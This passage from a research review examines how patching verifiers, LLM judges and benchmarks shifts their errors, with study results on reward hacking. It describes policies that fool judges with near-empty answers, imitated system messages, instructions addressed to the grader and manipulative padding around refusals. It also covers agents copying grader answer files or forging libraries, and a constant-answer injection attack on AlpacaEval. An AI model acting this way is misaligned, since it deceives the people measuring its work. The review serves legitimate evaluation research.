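There was good reason to patch the rule-based verifiers in this study. They rejected about 14% of correct answers and did worse on answers from stronger models. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

The first patch was the hybrid verifier described earlier, in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues initially used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, without extra training. They then tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning that model. They had both it and GPT-4o judge a larger model's answers to about 1,000 problems, then trained it on roughly 20,000 of its judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They also showed the fine-tuned version the original question, which the untrained version did not see.

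On a fixed set of cases, the second patch looked like a clear improvement. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the model now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. The whole hybrid system, which also accepts everything the rules accept, now accepted about one more of every hundred correct answers, with no loss of precision.

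Huang and colleagues used each verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems (DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1) and one set of general science questions. The table shows the best score from each run, which is the average over six benchmarks for mathematics and the GPQA-Diamond score for science. General-verifier is a fine-tuned model from another team.

| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
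|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untrained model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

To check the rewards' accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. In training on DeepScaleR with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped at around step 450, but GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The model had started to give nearly empty answers or long strings of meaningless text. In one example, the verifier claimed in its written reasoning that a response contained the reference answer when it did not, then concluded that the two matched.

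The score of 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage from training to the end. Differences of a point or two between runs could be chance, but training reward and GPT-4o's grades also diverged on the other two datasets, at about step 400 and step 200.

Fine-tuning the verifier to reduce false negatives introduced false positives that the fixed test did not detect. The verifier improved on the test's measure of false positives, but every response in the test and the fine-tuning data was a genuine attempt to solve a problem. The verifier was therefore neither trained nor tested on rejecting responses that made no attempt.

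Fine-tuning a verifier does not always have this result. Huang and colleagues saw no such divergence on any of the three datasets with General-verifier, which also writes out its reasoning. They also trained against xVerify-3B-Ia, a fine-tuned verifier that outputs only a verdict. The gap between its reward and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004, and the policy's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint trained with the model that had not been fine-tuned. They suggest that misleading text has less opportunity to affect the verdict when a verifier writes no reasoning, and that training on a simple right-or-wrong decision teaches the verifier to ignore irrelevant features. Although xVerify-3B-Ia is twice the size of the verifier that failed, size probably does not explain the difference, because a version with half a billion parameters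 was just as hard to fool.

### Old weaknesses and enlarged ones

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues built 13 families of misleading answers and tested how often each verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning had raised the acceptance rate for 11 families and lowered it for two. The table shows five of the families and the overall average.

| Kind of misleading answer | Untrained model | Fine-tuned model |
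|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Imitation of a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| Instructions addressed to the grader | 10.0% | 23.4% |
| Nearly empty answers | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Meaningless text | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Average of all 13 families | 12.3% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning introduced almost all of the verifier's weakness to imitated system messages, but the untrained model already had a serious weakness to claims of authority. The policy mainly exploited the fine-tuned verifier with nearly empty answers and meaningless text, rather than with either of these. The untrained model accepted nearly empty answers almost as often as the fine-tuned verifier did, and meaningless text twice as often, so these averages do little to explain why only the fine-tuned verifier failed. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained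 model, but the same starting policy did exploit the fine-tuned one.

A later experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a better explanation. It tested both verifiers on individual misleading answers and found that acceptance rates varied widely within a family of answers. The untrained model accepted one nearly empty answer on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned model accepted it on 63%, an increase that the family average had hidden.

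Lyu and colleagues then taught a small policy to produce some misleading answers and trained it on hard problems against each verifier, with three runs per verifier. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained one in one. By the opening section's definitions, this looks like an enlarged error, not a new one. The fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because in both studies only the fine-tuned verifier was given the original question. Nobody has tested the effects of fine-tuning and of including the question separately.

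Accuracy on fixed cases was again misleading. The fine-tuned verifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the untrained one.

### Why an error's trigger matters more than its frequency

Random errors weaken the training signal but usually leave it pointing the right way. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, whatever they contain. Right answers then earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, so training still favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi express the strength of the signal as

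J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

which is 0.6 here. In theory, a policy learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Experiments broadly agree, but J leaves some things out. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In a code-generation experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

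An exploitable error is different because the policy can change how often it occurs. Suppose a certain phrase makes the verifier accept any answer, and one answer in a thousand contains it, all of them wrong. An audit of ordinary outputs would find few errors. But the policy earns a reward each time it uses the phrase, so it becomes more likely to use it again. By the end of training, nearly every answer could contain the phrase, and the verifier would then accept nearly every answer, right or wrong.

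A policy will exploit a flaw in a checker only if it can find the trigger and the trigger earns reward reliably enough. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies discovered six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Some false positives also stay harmless in training. In a third experiment, weak test suites for programming tasks raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on held-out tests, and the share of wrong programs the weak suites accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

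Lyu and colleagues combine the policy's behaviour with the verifier's errors in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Exposure is the expected number of rewards a misleading pattern earns per step at the start of training. In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.46% of its answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, for an exposure of about 4.3. The judge accepted a second pattern 86% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.66% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.5. The policy exploited the more common pattern first. Across the 12 main runs in which any exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take over always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

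All the exploitation in these runs occurred on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets a boost of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This boost is about 1.9 on hard problems, where the judge accepted about 20% of answers, and about 0.7 on easy problems, where it accepted about 65%. A policy therefore gains more from fooling the judge on problems where it can rarely earn a reward honestly.

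Lyu and colleagues also simulated a patch by repeating four runs with a rule that blocked one misleading pattern. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy had been exploiting a different pattern, so it exploited that one again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. Exploitation then began 10 and 20 steps later, with the policy using another pattern that the judge had always accepted.

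This is unusually direct evidence of a patch moving a failure elsewhere, but the setup made it easy for the policy to switch exploits. The researchers had replaced about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples with misleading answers from 14 families, so it had already been trained on the alternatives. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of these families, and three control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. With an ordinary policy, blocking the one pattern it had found might delay the next exploit for much longer than 20 steps.

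### Hardening a judge against known exploits

Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu hardened a judge by fine-tuning it on inputs that had fooled it. With the original judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the hardened judge cut the mean number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets.

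The mean fell partly because a few disastrous runs no longer happened. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a typical run improved about fourfold. This is still the strongest evidence that patching known exploits can help in actual training, because the policy could have learned new exploits but learned none that caused a collapse.

When the researchers searched for new misleading inputs after the patch, they found some that hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The 31% figure is for a different judge from the one used in the training runs, so it does not measure how exposed those runs were. A search can also find inputs that a policy would be unlikely to produce by itself. Before hardening, similar searches had pushed acceptance above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which suggests that the patch made judges harder to fool in general, not only with the inputs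 in its training data.

The survey does not report testing the newly discovered inputs on the original judges, so it is unclear whether hardening created any of the remaining weaknesses. Hardening could also make a judge reject more correct answers, but the survey gives no figures on this.

Another method hardens the judge by training it to reject incomplete responses. This reduced the judge's acceptance rate for one known group of exploits to 0.1%, but the developers tested it only on a fixed set of cases.

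Occasional use of a trusted checker may not be enough to offset a faulty one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps was enough for errors that would otherwise have stalled learning, but errors that would have caused a collapse required it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

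### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers give a judge a rubric for each prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This introduces another possible source of error, because the judge may misapply the rubric or the rubric may omit something important.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used a panel of three frontier models to check the judge's verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit were marked as unmet by all three panel models.

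With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

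Replacing the judge did not move the errors to a different part of the rubric either. Both judges gave credit for criteria the response met only in part, for points it never stated, and for statements only on a related topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's problems, however. On the medical questions, the panel compared the policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

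The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, while 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can earn most of the credit by writing more, even when the judge applies the rubric accurately. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with a rebalanced rubric.

Part of the panel's preference for the original model may be bias, since Lukassen and colleagues found that some 2026 judges penalize padded answers. Such a bias would explain the loss of factual correctness less well. HealthBench cannot resolve this, because most of its weight also goes to criteria about what a response includes.

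The stronger judge still reduced the total damage, even though the rubric's flaw was present with both judges. On medical questions, the trained policy's overall quality rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the stronger one.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring responses on a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step. This should make it harder for a policy to rely on one template that satisfies the whole rubric, but it can't add criteria that the rubric is missing.

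### When the reference judge fails too

These experiments all need a better reference than the patched evaluator to show whether quality improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can learn to fool the reference too.

They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Some smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each smaller judge and had the reference judge grade the results. Agreement in the table is a standard statistic that equals 100 when two judges always agree.

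| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Did the reference judge rate the final policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Yes |

Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size, although larger judges delayed the exploitation. Adding rubrics raised agreement by two points but did not prevent the exploitation. The only successful judge in the table had lower agreement than both 14B judges, so agreement on fixed cases was again a poor predictor of a judge's success in training.

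The success was also misleading, because one policy trained with this judge had learned to refuse the user's request and surround the refusal with text that led the judge to score it highly. Liu and colleagues found this in all 100 outputs they inspected. The reference judge also gave these outputs high scores, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1.

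Liu and colleagues had already added rules against manipulation to the reference judge's prompt after seeing similar outputs in a preliminary study. They rewrote the prompt several times to target the new pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The small judge may have inherited the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had learned only from the reference judge's scores fooled those judges but not the reference. If the small judge did inherit those weaknesses, a reference judge is a poor measure of quality whenever developers have also used it to train or repair the evaluator. Huang and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of this problem, because GPT-4o both labelled the verifier's training data and provided the grades that revealed the collapse. However, benchmark scores also fell in that experiment, which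 independently confirmed that something had gone wrong.

### Hardened graders for agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that patches move errors elsewhere. It tested 13 models as agents, which use tools to complete tasks over many steps. The models could earn a good score by taking shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. Hardening the environment cut the share of runs with such exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

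An agent asked to find certain records in a large log found a file containing the answers and copied them. After Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent solved the task properly. This kind of patch removes an opportunity to cheat without changing how the grader judges work, so it is less likely to cause new grading errors. It also helped that the agent was able to do the task honestly.

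Thaman measured success by recomputing the results outside the agent's environment, so the finding that success did not fall is fairly solid. The exploit rate depends on a program that recognises six categories of exploit and could miss a new kind, but a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

The agents were not trained against the hardened graders, so they had no chance to learn new exploits through repeated reward. The result therefore shows that hardening can work without side effects on agents' existing behaviour, but not how long the protection would last in training. Some models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding about hard problems.

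### How narrowly researchers have tested patches

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies shows that researchers have tested almost every patch against only one kind of error, usually the one it was designed to fix. This makes it hard to say how common these side effects are. The table summarises the main groups.

| Patch | Errors in the tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting training for known error rates | Errors at fixed rates, correct answers in unexpected formats | No tests on exploitable false positives |
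| Using a stronger verifier | Correct answers that rules reject, exploits of judges | Studies rarely report the new verifier's own false positives |
| Hardening a judge | Known exploits | Training tests cover one pairing of policy and judge |
| Repairing reference answers and tests | Wrong labels, weak test suites | Covers only the cases someone audited |
| Hardening an agent's environment | Exploits of graders | Mostly tested without training |

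TinyV, one of the methods in the survey, uses a small trained model to recheck answers that the rules reject, the same design as Huang and colleagues' hybrid. TinyV reports that this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but does not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers. The gain may be entirely real, as it was with general-verifier, but a similar design led to the collapse when it used the fine-tuned verifier.

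Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives while a policy was training, and each covered one task or a few models. No study showed that a single patch could handle random, systematic and exploitable errors. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, although one study in the survey found that a Llama model resisted reward hacking in conditions where Qwen models of similar size did not.

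## What successive revisions of public benchmarks show

Public benchmarks give a longer record of patched evaluators than any single experiment, because outsiders keep using, attacking and auditing them after each revision. Most of the failures that people found after the revisions described here predated them. Only a few revisions demonstrably caused or worsened a failure. The clearest example is the length correction in AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for chat models.

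### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval gives every model the same 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The developers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers.

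The leaderboard then proved easy to game. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. In response, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

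P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length difference d is in standard deviations. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model.

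The researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The regression predicts a win rate of 68% with the length term and 50% without it.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correction also made scores less sensitive to instructions about length, though more for some models than for others.

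| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

For the last three models, the gap between concise and detailed answers is about as many points as before. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) later reported a similar weakness, in which changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Both results concern what remains of the original bias, not a new one.

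The correction created one new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept the ones that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the others to a few characters. The truncated answers lost, so the raw win rate was 3.7%. But the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would have won many of those comparisons with longer answers, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%. The researchers then changed the fitting procedure to discourage large values of φ, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

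The patch caused this error, because the raw and corrected scores come from the same answers and verdicts. Someone trying to cheat would gain little from it, because the versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had corrected win rates of at least 30% with their full answers.

### The constant answer

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed a more serious failure later that year in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant text in reply to every instruction. Text that merely praised itself won less than 1% of comparisons. The attack worked when the text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, including a fake instruction to output nothing and two empty answers, because the judge treated these as the real instruction and answers. A prefix optimised by random search made the attack stronger.

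| System | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| Best community submission | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Constant answer | 59.5 | 76.8 |
| Constant answer with optimised prefix | 76.9 | 86.5 |

The length correction enlarged this weakness but did not create it. The constant answer also does well on the raw score, and versions of it scored 83.0 on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The regression then raises its score because the answer is short. The optimised version ranks just behind the best community submission on the raw score, but first by eight points on the corrected score.

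The correction still looks worthwhile. Dubois and colleagues point out that the models that lost the most places under it were open models trained with reinforcement learning, so developers were plausibly already exploiting the length bias, perhaps without meaning to. The constant answer, by contrast, requires deliberate fraud that anyone reading the outputs would notice. Lamparth and colleagues group length control in evaluations with other corrections for a single bias, but neither of these side effects is bias substitution in their sense, because no model was trained on the corrected score.

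### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows people two anonymous answers to a prompt they wrote and asks which is better. In 2024 its operators introduced style control, a correction much like AlpacaEval's, which adds length and markdown formatting as variables in the regression that turns votes into ratings. The correction does not change the votes. Human voters would not choose the constant answer.

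It is hard to say whether the corrected ranking is more accurate. Other benchmarks use Arena as their standard, but there is no larger body of human judgments to check Arena against. Some formatting is also useful, as when a numbered list is the clearest way to give instructions, and a regression on votes can't separate this usefulness from voters simply liking lists.

The same doubt applies to AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena. Dubois and colleagues used the Arena ranking as a "silver standard" but acknowledged that its voters may focus on surface features. If the voters also favour long answers, a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking doesn't show that the length bias is gone.

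### RewardBench and its successor

RewardBench tests reward models, so an error in it can lead a developer to choose the wrong evaluator. In the original version, a reward model picks the better of two answers. Many of the prompts came from benchmarks that developers also use to test finished models. As reward models improved, their scores clustered near the top.

By late 2024, RewardBench scores had become a poor guide for comparing the top-scoring reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores went with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that scores tracked quality overall, but that a higher score did not reliably lead to a better model after training. Its explanation is that gains above about 90 mean little, and that it matters more how easily a policy can exploit the particular reward model.

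*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks. In most categories, the reward model must now find the one good answer among four. A new category covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises reward models that strongly prefer one correct answer to another.

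Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the revised benchmark than on the original. Much of that drop could come from the new format, which compares the correct answer with three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above a single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three 73% of the time (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. Comparisons on the same prompt are probably not independent, so the format's effect is likely smaller, but the drop still doesn't measure how inflated the old scores were.

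Scores on the new version, RewardBench 2, are good predictors of how well a reward model performs in best-of-n selection. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers to every question, the correlation between these scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

RewardBench 2 predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because their base model differed from the policy's. *R-Align* (2026) gives a starker example of two reward models with similar scores on RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in training with both, but the policy trained with one of them collapsed.

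The original RewardBench also had this gap, so the revision did not cause it. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in other reward-model benchmarks. Both versions of RewardBench measure accuracy on fixed answers, which also predicted success poorly in the training experiments described earlier.

### More tests for HumanEval

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, asks models to write short Python functions and runs a few tests on each. Incorrect functions often passed. HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that the extra tests lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes, by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. HumanEval's own reference solutions also had errors in 11% of cases.

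Extra tests can also reject correct programs, as happened with MBPP, a similar benchmark. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey looked at programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of them were wrong. The rest were correct, so the extended tests had created new false negatives.

A likely reason is that some new tests check cases that the problem statement doesn't cover, such as an empty list. If HumanEval+ has the same fault, the fall in pass rates overstates how much wrong code the original tests let through.

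### SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench (2023) uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code, and the edit counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. Some of those tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

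This review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 Verified tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

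The 2024 review cannot have caused these flaws. It removed tasks but did not change the tests in the remaining ones, so every over-strict test was already in the original SWE-bench. The audit covered only the hardest quarter of the benchmark and found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500.

Contamination was a separate problem. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description for some tasks, which means it had seen them in training. The review didn't cause this either, because the bug reports and their fixes have been public for years.

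OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and told other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. But Verified remained popular. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, calls it the de facto leaderboard benchmark and lists scores of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Claude Fable 5's score of 95% means it failed 25 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 57 of the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed, either by recalling the original fix or by guessing what the hidden tests required, and neither is much evidence of its ability to fix bugs.

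The same two models scored 80.0% and 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, and *Vibe Coding* uses the gap between their Verified and Pro scores to measure how inflated the Verified scores are. The gap isn't a safe measure of inflation, because Pro's tasks are harder and many of them were faulty as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review had found 200 broken tasks and human engineers had found 249, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

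SWE-Bench Pro had familiar kinds of flaws, including over-strict tests and incomplete task descriptions. Its developers had written fuller descriptions, but they took their tests from past code changes, as SWE-bench's developers had. Programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. The new benchmark therefore replaced the contaminated tasks but kept the source of the bad tests.

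### Repairing tests with language models

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified dealt with tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tests that accept incorrect ones in 49 of the benchmark's tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write code that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. On 11 tasks (22.4%), its code passed but behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input.

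The 28.5% figure that the opening section quoted from Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from the first version of this study. Rajan later found that three of the flagged tasks had accepted only the correct fix, which the attacking model had copied.

Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block the wrong solutions. A good test must accept the reference solution and reject the wrong one, and running it can check both. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 rejected it, the 61.9% defect rate mentioned earlier. The faults were mostly mundane, such as importing from the wrong place or getting a function's documented behaviour backwards. If a maintainer had added these faulty tests without running them, no correct solution could have passed.

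An obvious remedy is a loop that discards any test the reference solution fails and generates another. The study's first version, from June 2026, reported that this loop repaired 9 of 11 tasks. Rajan has since withdrawn the claim. Three of the 11 tasks had not needed repair, and a language model had judged whether the new tests blocked the wrong solutions, without the tests being run on them. The table gives the results for the other eight tasks.

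| Repair loop | Tasks repaired, according to the judge | Tasks repaired, confirmed by running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without a check on the reference solution | 7 | 1 |
| With a check on the reference solution | 5 | 2 |

The second row probably understates how well the loop works, because a file mix-up meant the model was writing tests against the wrong set of bad solutions in that run.

Later results are much better. Rajan found 324 wrong solutions in a public set of training data and, for 290 of them, produced a test that accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong one. The essential change was to run every test on both solutions instead of asking a judge.

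Rajan's check uses only one correct solution, so a new test could pass it and still reject a correct solution written another way. The over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, all accept the reference solution, since the same developers wrote both. When Rajan ran new tests for eight tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, on 437 solutions that had previously passed, the tests rejected 31. Language models had confirmed 12 of those as wrong, and nobody has reviewed the other 19.

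### Two large repairs in late 2026

SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers used a stricter check on their own repairs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. When a test required something the instruction left out, they usually added it to the instruction and left the test unchanged. For example, one test expected an application to be listed as "Sample", not "Sample.app", so they added a requirement to remove the ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new instruction alone. This can expose an over-strict test that running the reference solution never would.

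The reference solution now passes all 642 remaining tasks, and an empty submission fails them all. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4%. The researchers examined 18 tasks with repaired instructions that every earlier run had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. These scores leave little room to distinguish the best models, so the release includes a subset of 51 harder tasks.

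The maintainers also cut off internet access, which had let one model copy reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes remained when GitHub was blocked. Dan and colleagues also describe another team's separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

Closing the network led some agents to forge a software library that they could no longer download. They did this in their working environment, outside the code they submitted, and the tests accepted the result because the grader ran them in that same environment. This weakness already existed, but agents had less reason to exploit it while they could download what they needed, so the patch seems to have exposed it. Dan and colleagues don't report how often agents forged libraries when the network was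 open, so the evidence is not a controlled comparison. They fixed the problem before release by grading each submission in a fresh copy of the environment.

Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 that accept a wrong solution. The repair probably did not cause these errors, since Dan and colleagues changed the content of only one task's tests, by adding an assertion. But nobody has checked this by running the same attack on the old version. Because the attack was deliberate, its success rate does not show how often models usually pass with wrong solutions. Among 1,344 passing submissions from leading models on DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong.

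The best before-and-after comparison comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the tasks in version 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but the rankings stayed very similar (a correlation of 0.958), and no agent moved more than three places. Much of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

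Some suggested repairs would only have hidden the symptom, for example by loosening the pattern that an answer had to match, which could let wrong answers through. The maintainers therefore reviewed each change before accepting it. Version 2.1 has no known new errors, but it kept some old ones. Rajan found four wrong solutions among 142 passing runs on version 2, and version 2.1 fixes none of the weaknesses that let them pass.

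### Which failures the revisions caused

New failures turn up even when nobody has changed the evaluator, so the failures that follow each fix in these histories were not necessarily caused by it. When Rajan repeated the attack on the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of tasks that accepted a wrong solution rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs. The tests were identical, so the increase came entirely from the stronger attacker.

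Closer scrutiny has a similar effect. Six engineers found problems in SWE-bench Verified that three had missed. Tasks can also break when outside software or websites change. Buchanan and colleagues traced 12 of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks at least partly to such changes after the benchmark's release.

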